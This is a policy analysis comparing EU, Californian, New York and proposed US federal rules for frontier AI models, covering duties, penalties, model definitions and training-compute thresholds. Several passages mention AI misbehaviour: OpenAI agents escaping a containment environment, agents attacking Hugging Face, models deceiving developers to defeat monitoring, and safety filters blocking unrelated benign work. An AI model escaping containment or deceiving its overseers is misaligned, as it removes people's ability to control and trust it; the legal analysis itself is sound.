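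The EU amended the AI Act just before enforcement began. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* sets out the main changes in Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which took effect on 27 July 2026, and none of them alters the duties in Articles 51 to 55. The regulation extended the AI Office's supervision to certain AI systems built by the same company as the underlying model. It also postponed most of the rules on high-risk systems, which are the act's main rules on uses. The new dates are December 2027 for systems used in areas such as employment and essential services, and August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. The EU is therefore enforcing the act's rules on models more than a year before most of its rules on high-risk uses.

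### The first European enforcement

The AI Office had spent the previous year in what it calls technical compliance dialogues with providers, which it still describes as its "first tool of choice". On 24 August 2026 it sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the questions covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reported that dozens of companies received requests.

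Some of the requests concerned the summer's incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, says the office found that the documents both companies had volunteered were insufficient. Legal experts dispute whether the act covers these events.

The act's text can be read either way on whether it covers models before release. It excludes research and development models both in its definition of a general-purpose model and, as IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes, in the article on its scope. OpenAI could therefore argue that the unreleased model most involved in the Hugging Face attack was outside the act. But Article 55 also requires providers to deal with risks that stem from a model's "development", and that word would have little effect if everything before release were exempt. One way to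 reconcile the provisions is to apply the act to a model's earlier development once the model reaches the market. That reading would leave out a model that the company never sells. It would also make the duty hard to enforce at the time of the test, when nobody knows for certain whether the model will be released.

In late November the Commission was still questioning the two companies, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The AI Office has other ways to learn about problems. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes a secure channel for whistleblowers at AI companies and another for businesses that build products on someone else's model. A scientific panel of sixty independent experts also supports the office.

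### California, New York and Illinois

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Some of its duties apply to every frontier developer and others only to large ones.

According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, every frontier developer must publish a report with each new or substantially modified model, covering the model's languages, its intended uses and any restrictions on use, among other things. Large developers must add the results of their catastrophic risk assessments. The duty to publish concerns the release, although much of the information describes the model. Two other duties concern the developer's conduct. Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to the public. They also may not retaliate against employees who raise concerns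 about catastrophic risk.

A large developer's main duty is to publish and follow its safety framework. The framework must cover governance and the security of model weights. It must also explain how the company sets capability thresholds, tests its models against them, chooses safeguards, and uses the results to decide whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house. The duty applies to the developer's conduct, but the framework's contents also cover the model and its release. Large developers must also give staff a confidential way to report problems.

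The attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a large developer for each violation, including a failure to follow its own framework. A smaller company that trained a model above the compute threshold would still have to publish its report and disclose incidents, but would not face that fine if it failed to.

The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, would have barred a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments replaced that prohibition with requirements modelled on SB 53. Large developers must publish and follow a framework and report a safety incident within 72 hours. The amended act also sets up an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. Penalties reach $1 million for a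 first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Illinois legislators passed SB 315, which has the same core as the other two laws, shortly before the Great American AI Act draft appeared. Members of Congress who want a federal law treat the three state laws as one group. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* names all three as "closely related" statutes that the bill's preemption clause is meant to override.

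### Whether the state laws set a level of safety

ARI is right that neither SB 53 nor the amended RAISE Act requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate, but both do more than make companies publish and follow their own policies.

SB 53 requires a developer to describe its thresholds and safeguards in its framework, but does not specify where a threshold must be or how well a safeguard must work. Suppose a developer promises in its framework not to release any model that gives a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon until outside testers have failed to get past the model's safeguards. If the developer's own tests find such an ability and it releases the model without the outside tests, it has broken its framework, and California can seek a penalty. If the developer had promised only that senior staff would consider the test results, they could consider alarming results,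 release the model anyway and still comply with the framework.

A company can also weaken its framework. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Customers, journalists and legislators can then criticize the change, but the law does not require the justification to be good.

New York's amendments support this reading, because the legislature considered a rule about unacceptable risk and removed it. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds the same pattern across the states up to June 2026. The strictest bills made little progress, while modest ones that matched what companies already did became law.

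Still, several duties do not depend on what a company chooses to promise. The law sets deadlines for reporting incidents, and even a company with a weak framework must tell California if someone steals its weights and people die as a result. The law also specifies the subjects a framework must cover, forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and protects whistleblowers.

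AEI defends this design by arguing that the technology changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up, so mandatory transparency is the right place to start. The argument is strongest against detailed technical rules, such as a list of approved tests, because those would go out of date quickly. It is weaker against a general duty like the one New York dropped, since what counts as "unreasonable" risk can change as new tests and safeguards appear. But a developer may not know in advance what would satisfy a general duty. Public frameworks and incident reports could eventually help by giving courts and regulators something to compare a company's conduct with.

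### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, worked together on the draft Great American AI Act, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) mentions provisions on fraud, AI education, whistleblowers and energy use in data centres, and a permanent legal basis for CAISI, the federal centre that evaluates AI models.

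In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considered the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it would override so much state law.

*Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that the sponsors introduced the frontier provisions as a separate bill in July. The bill, called the FRONTIER Act, sets duties in three tiers, with each tier adding to the duties of the one before.

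The lowest tier covers every developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. As in California, these developers would have to publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified model. They would also have to report a critical safety incident to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one had occurred. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they would have 24 hours to tell law enforcement.

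The release report must include any catastrophic risk assessments that the company conducted under its safety framework, but the bill requires frameworks only from larger companies. A smaller developer without a framework could apparently meet the reporting requirement without including any risk assessment.

A "large" developer is one that, over the previous three years, took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. The spending test resembles the one Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed, but here it applies only to companies that have also passed the compute threshold. In the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), companies in this tier would have to do the following:

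- write, publish and comply with a safety framework that covers every frontier model they have
- hire an independent auditor each year to check whether they followed it, and publish the report with sensitive parts removed
- send the Under Secretary a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months
- register with the government and renew the registration every year.

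Most of these duties concern the developer's conduct. Registration comes closest to controlling the model, since an unregistered large developer could not "develop, deploy, or operate" one. To register, the company would file its ownership and contact details and pay a fee. This would not work like a licence, because the registration provisions give the government no grounds to refuse.

"Very large" developers are those that had more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period. They would also have to hire a government-licensed verification organisation to judge whether their safety measures were adequate and report at least every six months. Its assessment would cover internal use as well as released models. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of any frontier model that presented an imminent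 catastrophic risk. This power applies to all three tiers and regulates the model itself more directly than anything else in the bill.

### How far the bill goes beyond the states

The FRONTIER Act differs from the state laws in two ways that affect the level of safety. It would give the Under Secretary 180 days to write minimum requirements for frameworks, so a company could no longer decide everything in its own framework. How demanding those requirements are would depend almost entirely on the Under Secretary. The bill would also require verifiers to check that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

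However, the bill does not clearly require a company to meet that standard. If a verifier found a very large developer's safeguards inadequate, it would recommend corrections, and the company would have 14 days to describe what it had done or intended to do. The bill penalizes a company that fails to hire a verifier, denies it access, ignores the deadline or misrepresents the facts, but it lists no penalty for a company that answers on time and declines the advice. The Under Secretary could close this gap by regulation, because the bill calls for rules on when corrective action becomes mandatory. Without such rules, the government's strongest response would be an emergency order, which it could issue only if the danger was imminent.

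The bill's definition of a critical safety incident also includes "loss of control" of a model without defining that phrase, which makes it uncertain whether all the incidents of summer 2026 would qualify. OpenAI's agents escaped an environment that was meant to contain them, which seems to qualify. It is less clear that Anthropic lost control of its models, since they were attacking targets as instructed and had internet access only because of a configuration mistake. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, reported that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, wanted to add language on containment after the Hugging Face attack.

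Subramanyam also wanted the committee to take up the bill in September. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists six sponsors, three from each party, and a referral to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the science committee on 23 July. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

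### Federal testing, and rules in other countries

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The bill would have the Department of Energy run a testing programme for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer could not release such a model without taking part and supplying the information the department asked for. Developers that broke this rule would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

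This bill ties testing to release more tightly than any of the other American measures. Developers would have to take part in the programme to release a model, but they would not have to pass a test. The department would use what it learned to recommend a permanent system of oversight to Congress.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, sets safety duties for models above a compute threshold. China mainly regulates AI services offered to the public, through security assessments and registration. The UK has relied on companies' voluntary cooperation with its AI Security Institute.

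### Comparing duties and penalties

The same duty can be much stricter in one law than in another. In the table, "through the framework" means that the law requires the company to have a policy on the subject and follow it, but lets the company decide most of the policy's content.

| Duty | What it concerns | EU AI Act | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test for dangerous capabilities | Model | Direct duty | Through the framework | Through the framework, with federal minimum requirements |
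| Reduce the risks found | Model and developer's conduct | Direct duty | Through the framework | Through the framework, plus a verifier's judgement for the largest companies |
| Protect the weights | Developer's conduct | Direct duty | Through the framework | Through the framework |
| Publish a report on a new model | Release | Public summary of training content only | Yes | Yes |
| Report serious incidents | Developer's conduct | Without undue delay | 15 days | 72 hours |
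| Report on risks from internal use | Developer's conduct | No separate duty | Normally every three months | Normally every three months |
| Hire an independent auditor | Developer's conduct | Not in Articles 51 to 55 | No | Every year |

SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act address internal use more explicitly than the EU act, though the EU act's duties are otherwise more direct. A company that kept its best model in-house would have clear reporting duties under California's SB 53 but could argue that it had none under the EU act.

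Penalties vary even more than duties. The EU can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). For a company with €40 billion in turnover, the limit would be €1.2 billion. California's limit of $1 million per violation is at most 0.2 per cent of a large developer's yearly revenue. The FRONTIER Act has the same $1 million figure but counts each day as a new violation, so a year-long breach could cost $365 million. Ignoring an emergency order could cost $10 million a day, and a wilful violation would be a crime.

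## Defining the model and the point at which duties begin

SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act call for a public report when a developer releases a new or substantially modified model. To know whether a report is due, the developer has to know what counts as one model and how much it can change before it becomes another. If a law leaves this open, a company could describe every release as an update to an old model and never report again, or a regulator could demand a report on every copy the developer saves during training.

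### A model as a set of numbers

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a U.S. House of Representatives discussion draft from June 2026, defines a model as "the set of parameter values or weights that define a particular mathematical function", provided that machine learning produced those values from training data. This definition is easy to apply because an inspector can compare two files and check whether they hold the same numbers.

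This definition leaves out most of what surrounds the weights when a model is running, including any connected web browser or laboratory robot, any filter that blocks dangerous answers, and the prompt, which is the written instructions the model receives. The number of copies doesn't matter either. A thousand copies of the same weights are legally one model, although the agents that attacked Hugging Face got further together than any of them could have alone.

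The FRONTIER Act, which grew out of the draft, drops this definition. The text from the U.S. House of Representatives gives "artificial intelligence model" the meaning it has in section 5002 of the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. That section defines artificial intelligence but does not appear to define a model. If Congress passed the bill unchanged, a court might have to decide whether "model" means the weights or something closer to a whole system. The same text has the compute threshold as "10✖26", which literally means 260 operations. A court could easily correct that, since the summary from Rep. Trahan's office gives the intended figure of 10^26. The missing definition is harder to supply because more than one definition would be sensible.

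A statute can define a model narrowly, by its weights, and still require the developer to assess it with the tools it will have in practice. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk partly does this by covering harm from a model combined with other software, provided the model contributed materially to the harm.

### An example: model M

Suppose a developer trains a large model, M, with 1.44 × 10^26 operations, a figure it can estimate from the size of the model and the amount of training data. It then does three things:

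- It distils M into a smaller and cheaper model, M-mini, by training M-mini to imitate M's answers.
- It lets a customer fine-tune M on the customer's own data, which takes another 4 × 10^25 operations.
- It sells M in two versions. Anyone can use M-Public, which has filters against dangerous requests about biology and hacking. M-Vetted has fewer filters, and only organisations that the developer has checked can use it.

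Under the June draft's definition, M, M-mini and the customer's fine-tuned version are three models, while M-Public and M-Vetted are one.

M-mini is a separate model because it has its own weights. It is a frontier model only if its own training took more than 10^26 operations, and the draft does not specify whether the computing used to train M counts towards that total. M-mini could therefore have much of M's ability without being subject to any of the legal duties that apply to M. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered OpenAI's o1-mini, a far smaller version of o1, even though it beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. They also ask whether a compute count should include the computing that generates synthetic training data. That question applies to M-mini because distillation trains it on M's answers.

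The EU would probably treat M-mini as part of M. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) mention distillation as one of the techniques that make it hard to say where a model begins and ends. They therefore treat everything a provider develops from one large pretraining run as the same model. If M-mini had its own large pretraining run before the distillation, the answer would be less clear.

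The customer's version is a new model under the June draft because its weights differ from M's. On a literal reading, changing even one weight would create a new model. Some fine-tuning services leave the original weights unchanged and store a small set of extra weights to use with them, but the combination still computes a different function.

It is harder to say whose model this is. The EU guidelines suggest looking at who controls the weights, for example when a customer fine-tunes through an API. If M's weights never leave the developer's machines, the developer might count as the one that modified M, even though the customer chose the data. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that a later AI Office document also links responsibility to how much the model was modified and to operational control.

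### The same weights in two products

Anthropic already sells a model the way the developer sells M. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are "the same underlying model", according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, and anyone can use it. Organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Nachez's *Same model, different safeguards* describes the safeguards on the first pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as a layer that Anthropic keeps separate from the weights and applies when the model runs.

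Even so, the products perform differently. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 percentage points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. The gap arose because Fable's cybersecurity safeguards interfered with tasks unrelated to hacking. A regulator who saw only Fable's score would underestimate what the weights can do.

One product can also contain more than one model. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable 5 passed certain requests about hacking, biology, chemistry or copying its abilities into another model to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. According to paddo, every successful attack in Anthropic's attack tests on the next version ran on the fallback model. A safety assessment limited to Fable's main weights would have missed all of these attacks.

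Outsiders may not be able to tell whether a developer has changed a model's weights or its safeguards. In July 2026, users complained that Fable 5 had become less intelligent. Its weights were the same, but a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. Independent testers worked this out within a day, though it would be better for a regulator to have the right to ask the developer.

A statute that covers M therefore has to separate facts about the weights from facts about each product:

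| Fact | Where it belongs | What follows for M |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute and training data | Weights | One figure and one description cover both versions |
| What the model can do without filters | Weights | The developer can test once, with the filters off |
| Protection against theft | Weights | A thief gets M without the filters of either version |
| Filters, tools and conditions of access | Product | The developer has to describe and test each version |
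| Score of the finished product | Product | M-Public's score does not show M's full ability |
| A serious incident | Both | The report should identify the version and the weights |

Similarly, under the EU guidelines, a provider cannot argue that its model falls outside the systemic-risk category because it has safeguards or plans to add them, but it can count those safeguards towards its duty to reduce the risk. The developer could therefore cite the filters on M-Public as evidence that it was managing M's risks, but not as grounds for exempting M.

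### When a modified model becomes a new one

Under the final text of SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed, fine-tuning a covered model would have created another covered model if it took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million at average cloud prices, according to the text quoted by LawAI. The customer's fine-tune of M, at 4 × 10^25 operations, exceeds the compute limit and would probably have exceeded the cost limit too. LawAI wrote soon after the veto that training with more than 10^26 operations cost over $100 million, and at that rate the fine-tune would cost at least $40 million. Prices would have to fall by three quarters to bring it down to the cost limit. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the compute limit, but the $10 million limit was part of the statute.

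Under the EU guidelines, a customer who modifies a model normally becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Training M took 1.44 × 10^26 operations, so the threshold is 4.8 × 10^25. The customer used 4 × 10^25, or about 28 per cent of the original amount, and so does not become a provider.

That result assumes the customer can find out or estimate M's training compute. If it cannot, the guidelines replace the limit with a third of the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24. The same fine-tune is then twelve times over the limit. The developer could therefore change the customer's legal position just by disclosing that figure, which is odd for a rule about how much a model has changed. Since M is a systemic-risk model, a customer above the limit would have to notify the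 Commission and take on the duties to assess and reduce systemic risk. Its documentation would have to cover only the modification.

The Commission uses a proportion because training on a given amount of data takes more computing for a larger model, so a fixed limit would catch a modest change to a huge model and miss a thorough reworking of a small one. The Commission's *General FAQ* expects most fine-tuning to fall below the limit, and the guidelines describe the rule as mainly forward-looking. But the amount of computing is a poor measure of what the customer taught the model. A short fine-tune that trained M to stop refusing dangerous requests could matter far more than a long one on tax law. The guidelines leave some room for this, since their underlying test is whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The one-third figure is only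 an indication, and the guidelines are not binding.

Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the EU limit does not apply to the original developer. M's developer could use 10^26 more operations on M, and it would still be the same model under EU law. But the developer's duty to assess systemic risk continues for as long as the model exists.

The FRONTIER Act sets no numerical threshold for modifications. It uses "material modification" only for changes to a company's safety framework, and "substantial modification" for changes to a model. A modification is substantial if it is "a significant change in how such model is deployed" and makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. The examples are enabling a new fine-tuning capability, releasing weights and adding a feature. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write more detailed criteria.

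This definition works well for changes to a product. If the developer first released M-Public and later offered M-Vetted with fewer filters, the weights would stay the same but a new report would probably be due. The bill would be clearer if it listed the removal of a safeguard among its examples. Publishing M's weights would certainly count, even though they would not change.

It works less well for retraining, which changes the model but not necessarily how anyone deploys it. A retrained M might still need a report as a "new" model, but the bill does not say how much retraining makes a model new. Confusingly, the bill also uses the same term when it counts compute, referring to "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other substantial modification", which makes sense only if a substantial modification is a kind of training.

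The customer's position under the bill is also uncertain. The compute count includes the original training run and any later training that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". On one reading, the customer's version totals 1.84 × 10^26 operations, and anyone who fine-tuned M even slightly would become a frontier developer. The better reading is probably that a company must itself use more than 10^26 operations, because the bill defines a frontier developer as one that has trained a model using that amount. The June draft avoided the problem by counting only what the developer "of such model" does to it.

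| Rule | Limit for the customer's fine-tune | Result at 4 × 10^25 operations |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million | New covered model, if the cost also exceeds the limit |
| EU guidelines, M's compute known | 4.8 × 10^25 operations | Customer is not a provider |
| EU guidelines, M's compute unknown | About 3.3 × 10^24 operations | Customer is a provider, with systemic-risk duties |
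| FRONTIER Act | No number | Customer probably not covered, but M's developer may owe a report when it first offers fine-tuning |

The last row reflects different views of who can foresee the danger. Under the FRONTIER Act, the original developer is expected to think about fine-tuning before offering it. The Commission believes the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how a very large modification will change the risk, so it gives the duty to whoever makes the modification. A statute could use both rules, with the developer responsible for ordinary fine-tuning and the customer for anything above a limit. It should count successive fine-tunes by the same customer together, or a customer could stay under the limit by splitting the work into stages.

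### When duties begin

A law can impose duties on a model's developer at any point from the first plans for training to release. Earlier duties can prevent more harm, but the developer knows less about the model when it has to comply.

| Starting point | What the developer can know | What the law can still prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Planned training | Computing budget, data and a forecast of abilities | The training run and everything after it |
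| Start of training | Much the same, with the resources now committed | Theft of the weights, if security is ready |
| Checkpoint, a copy saved during training | Test results for an unfinished model | Further training and use of the checkpoint |
| Completion | Test results for the finished model | Internal use and release |
| Internal use | How the model behaves in real work | Wider internal access and release |
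| Release | Test results, safeguards and intended customers | Further use through an API, but not use of published weights |

In the EU, a duty can begin while a developer is still planning a training run. Developers allocate computing before a large run, so under the guidelines they should estimate the total before they start and notify the Commission within two weeks if it will pass the threshold. The notice gives the estimate to two significant figures and explains the method. A developer that expects to stay below the threshold still has to monitor its total, in case training goes on longer than planned. It is reasonable to impose this duty early because the developer knows its computing budget. If the developer had to describe M's dangerous abilities at this point, it could only give a forecast.

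American bills more often impose duties from the start of training. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company becomes a frontier developer once it has "initiated the training of" a frontier model, but the bill defines a frontier model as one that *was* trained with more than 10^26 operations. No such model exists on the first day of training, so the provision works only if the threshold refers to the size of the planned run. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal for a federal law, solves this by including a model that is "undergoing training intended to use" at least 10^26 operations. A drafter would also need to say which run counts. The EU guidelines start from the large pretraining run that builds a model's general abilities and leave out the smaller experiments before it.

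Actual weights can first be tested, or stolen, when training produces a checkpoint. A low score on an early checkpoint gives limited reassurance because later training may bring out abilities that the checkpoint did not show. The EU guidelines suggest continuous risk assessment, with more thorough work at regular intervals and before key decisions. This avoids setting the same checkpoint for every developer.

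Requiring a full assessment before a model's first internal use or release, whichever came first, would be safer than requiring it when the model is complete. A developer can always train a model a little more, so it could go on calling the model unfinished while its staff used it every day. Ball and Ramakrishnan also raise the possibility of models that keep learning after release, which would never be complete.

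A release is easier to identify, although the law still has to define it. The FRONTIER Act defines deployment much as SB 53 does, so offering M-Vetted to a few hospitals would count. The developer may publish the report at the same time as the model, so the public need not get advance warning. If the first customers were bound to secrecy for security reasons, the developer could delay publication, but it would have to send the report to the Under Secretary by the time those customers got access.

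### Internal use

Suppose the developer's staff use M for four months before its release to write code and design experiments for its successor. No third party has access, so this is not deployment under SB 53 or the FRONTIER Act. To cover this internal use, a law has to widen the definition of deployment or create a separate duty.

ARI takes the simpler approach of defining deployment to include internal use. Its standards would then apply to M from the first day of the four months. ARI reasons that models in internal use can reach dangerous capability thresholds before the public has access to them.

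The FRONTIER Act requires a large developer to send quarterly risk summaries and to explain in its framework how it decides whether to use a model internally. The June draft would also have required the framework to cover the risk of a model getting around oversight during internal use. The July bill drops that requirement but adds a reportable incident, in which a model deceives its developer to defeat controls or monitoring. The incident is reportable only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

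The EU act applies to models on the market. This seems to exclude internal use, but the Commission's guidelines count a model as on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. If M ran the developer's customer accounts, it would probably qualify. Using M for research on its successor is a harder case, because the product that depends on that research does not exist yet. A court might reject the Commission's reading, since the act defines making a model available as supplying it for distribution or use on the EU market.

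None of these texts settles when testing becomes use. The incidents of summer 2026 happened during tests, so a duty that began only with "use" might have missed them. A statute could avoid the question by starting the duty when the model first gets access to the internet, the developer's working code or systems that hold other people's data, whether the company calls the activity a test or a job.

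### Periodic reports instead of new models

A law can avoid some of these definitions by requiring reports at fixed intervals. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe one option, regular company-wide disclosures, without endorsing it. A single report could then cover M, M-mini and any unfinished checkpoints. ARI similarly proposes that developers report confidentially every quarter on one subject, the automation of AI research. These reports would cover measures that an auditor could check and how far people still oversee the work.

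The main weakness of quarterly reporting is that a model could be released and replaced between two reports. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and Fable 5.2 on 9 November. ARI therefore adds a separate filing within four business days of any material change, the same period that American securities law generally gives listed companies to report major events. This again requires a definition of material change, but mistakes matter less because a company that wrongly treats a change as immaterial would still have to include it in the next quarterly report.

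Periodic reports also cannot replace a duty that must be met before a release, above all before the publication of weights. If the developer planned to publish M's weights in February, a report due in March would be too late to affect the decision. Periodic reports suit internal use, where there may be no single event to trigger a duty.

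## Setting a coverage threshold with computing power and money

Coverage under most frontier AI laws depends first on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. The threshold is 10^25 operations in the EU and 10^26 in the American laws and bills, some of which also set thresholds for what the developer earns or spends.

### Why legislators count operations

Regulators cannot test every model for dangerous abilities, so they need a simple way to decide which ones to examine closely. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a report for the European Commission's research service, gives four reasons for using the amount of computing power, or compute, that goes into training a model. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable. The developer can estimate the figure before training starts. Outsiders, such as a cloud company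 that rents out the chips, could check it without seeing the developer's secrets. And large training runs are expensive, so the rule leaves out most small firms.

Computing power is linked to capability through what researchers call scaling laws. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) explains that as developers add computing power and data, a model's errors in predicting text fall so regularly that developers can roughly forecast the result of a training run. Those errors track practical skill reasonably well, though models sometimes have abilities that nobody forecast. Computing power is a better guide than the number of parameters alone because it reflects both the size of the model and the amount of text used to train it, and a huge model trained on little text will perform poorly.

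Compute is still only a rough proxy for capability, which is itself only a rough proxy for risk. Two models trained with equal compute can differ in ability, and a model can be less dangerous than an equally able one if its developer removed most virology from the training data. LawAI also warns of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people start aiming at it. As an example, Toner and Fist note that many customers split large payments into smaller ones because American banks must report transactions above $10,000.

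A threshold based only on computing power would also cover models that nobody is worried about. The EU has a separate, lower threshold for its basic duties, which the European Commission combines with a test of what the model produces. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A chess or weather model trained with 10^24 operations is therefore not covered. The American laws achieve a similar result by covering only foundation models.

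### Calculating the figure for M and M-mini

For a language model, the standard estimate is

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is training compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The 6 comes from the two halves of a training step. In the forward pass, the model processes a token and makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter. In the backward pass, the training algorithm works out how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four more.

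Suppose M uses 400 billion parameters for each token and trained on 60 trillion tokens. Its training compute is 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (6 × 10^13), or 1.44 × 10^26 operations. M-mini, the smaller model that learned from M's answers, has 30 billion parameters and trained on 20 trillion tokens, so its training compute is 3.6 × 10^24 operations. M is above both legal thresholds and M-mini is below both.

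The Commission gives the formula for dense models, which use all their parameters for each token, so it needs care with models that use only some of them. If M had 2 trillion parameters in total but used 400 billion for each token, putting the total into the formula would make the answer five times too high.

A developer can also estimate training compute from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the training time in seconds, each chip's peak speed and the share of that speed achieved. The Commission's worked example uses Nvidia's H100 chip, with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second, and assumes 50 per cent utilisation. On those figures, 50,000 chips would train M in about 67 days. An inspector with both estimates could compare them, a check that Erben and colleagues also discuss. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that, in practice, regulators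 rely on the figures companies report and have no independent technical means of verifying them.

The Commission accepts any method that the developer believes is accurate to within 30 per cent. M's true figure could therefore be anywhere from about 1.0 to 1.9 × 10^26, which is over the American threshold even at the bottom of the range. A developer that reported 9 × 10^24 could have used 1.17 × 10^25 and unknowingly exceeded the EU threshold.

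### What else goes into the count

If M wrote all of M-mini's training text, the EU guidelines require the developer to count the computing used to generate that text, unless the text is publicly accessible. Generating text requires only forward passes, so this adds about 2 × (4 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13), or 1.6 × 10^25 operations. M-mini's total rises to about 2.0 × 10^25, twice the EU threshold, and more than four fifths of it comes from running M. This matters if M-mini had its own large pretraining run and so might count as a separate model from M.

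The developer must also count the computing power used to generate text that it threw away. If M wrote ten drafts for each one that M-mini learned from, M-mini's total would be about 1.64 × 10^26, higher than M's own. The developer could bring the figure back down to 3.6 × 10^24 by publishing the text, because the Commission exempts public synthetic data, which a developer may be unable to tell apart from other public data. Few companies would use this loophole, since publishing 20 trillion tokens of M's writing would let competitors train on it too.

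SB 53's rule for counting computing power does not mention synthetic data. On the simple figures, M-mini is below California's line whether or not the computing power used for M's writing counts. With the ten drafts, M-mini would be above or below the line depending on whether it counts, and the statute leaves that open.

Synthetic data is only one of several disputes that Ball and Ramakrishnan raise about compute counts. The EU guidelines settle some of them:

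| Computing used for | Does it count towards the EU's 10^25 line? |
|---|---|
| Private synthetic data, including discarded text | Yes |
| Training M, when M later teaches M-mini | No |
| Reinforcement learning on the model itself | Yes |
| Training a separate model that scores the attempts | No |
| Safety tests | No |
| Failed experiments whose results the developer discards | No |
| Steps repeated after a crash | Not addressed directly |
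| Learning from users after release | Unclear |

Whether a model is covered can depend on whether the law counts the computation used for reinforcement learning. If a model's pretraining took 9 × 10^25 operations and post-training made up a fifth of all training computation, the total would be about 1.1 × 10^26. The model would then exceed the American threshold only if the law counted both stages. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), an earlier paper with the same title as the European report, recommends counting only the large pretraining run, because otherwise developers would have to measure again after every round of fine-tuning. Erben and colleagues would count all computation that directly updates the model's parameters, with listed exceptions. Their rule takes more work to apply but fits current methods better, because post-training now uses a substantial share of the computing budget.

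Long training runs often crash, and the developer then goes back to the last saved checkpoint and repeats the steps since then. The lost work did not shape the final weights, so there is a good argument for leaving it out of the compute count. A developer that calculates compute from how long its chips ran would then have to subtract the lost work.

Continual learning makes training compute harder to count, because if a model learned from its users after release, some of the computing used to answer them would also be training. Suppose M-mini processed a trillion tokens a day. Even counting only forward passes, it would use 6 × 10^22 operations daily and go from 3.6 × 10^24 to the EU threshold in about 107 days, whether or not it had learned anything important. It is unclear whether the AI Act counts this computing. Its recital on cumulative compute refers to activities that improve a model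 "prior to deployment", but the Commission expects developers to monitor the total throughout the model's life.

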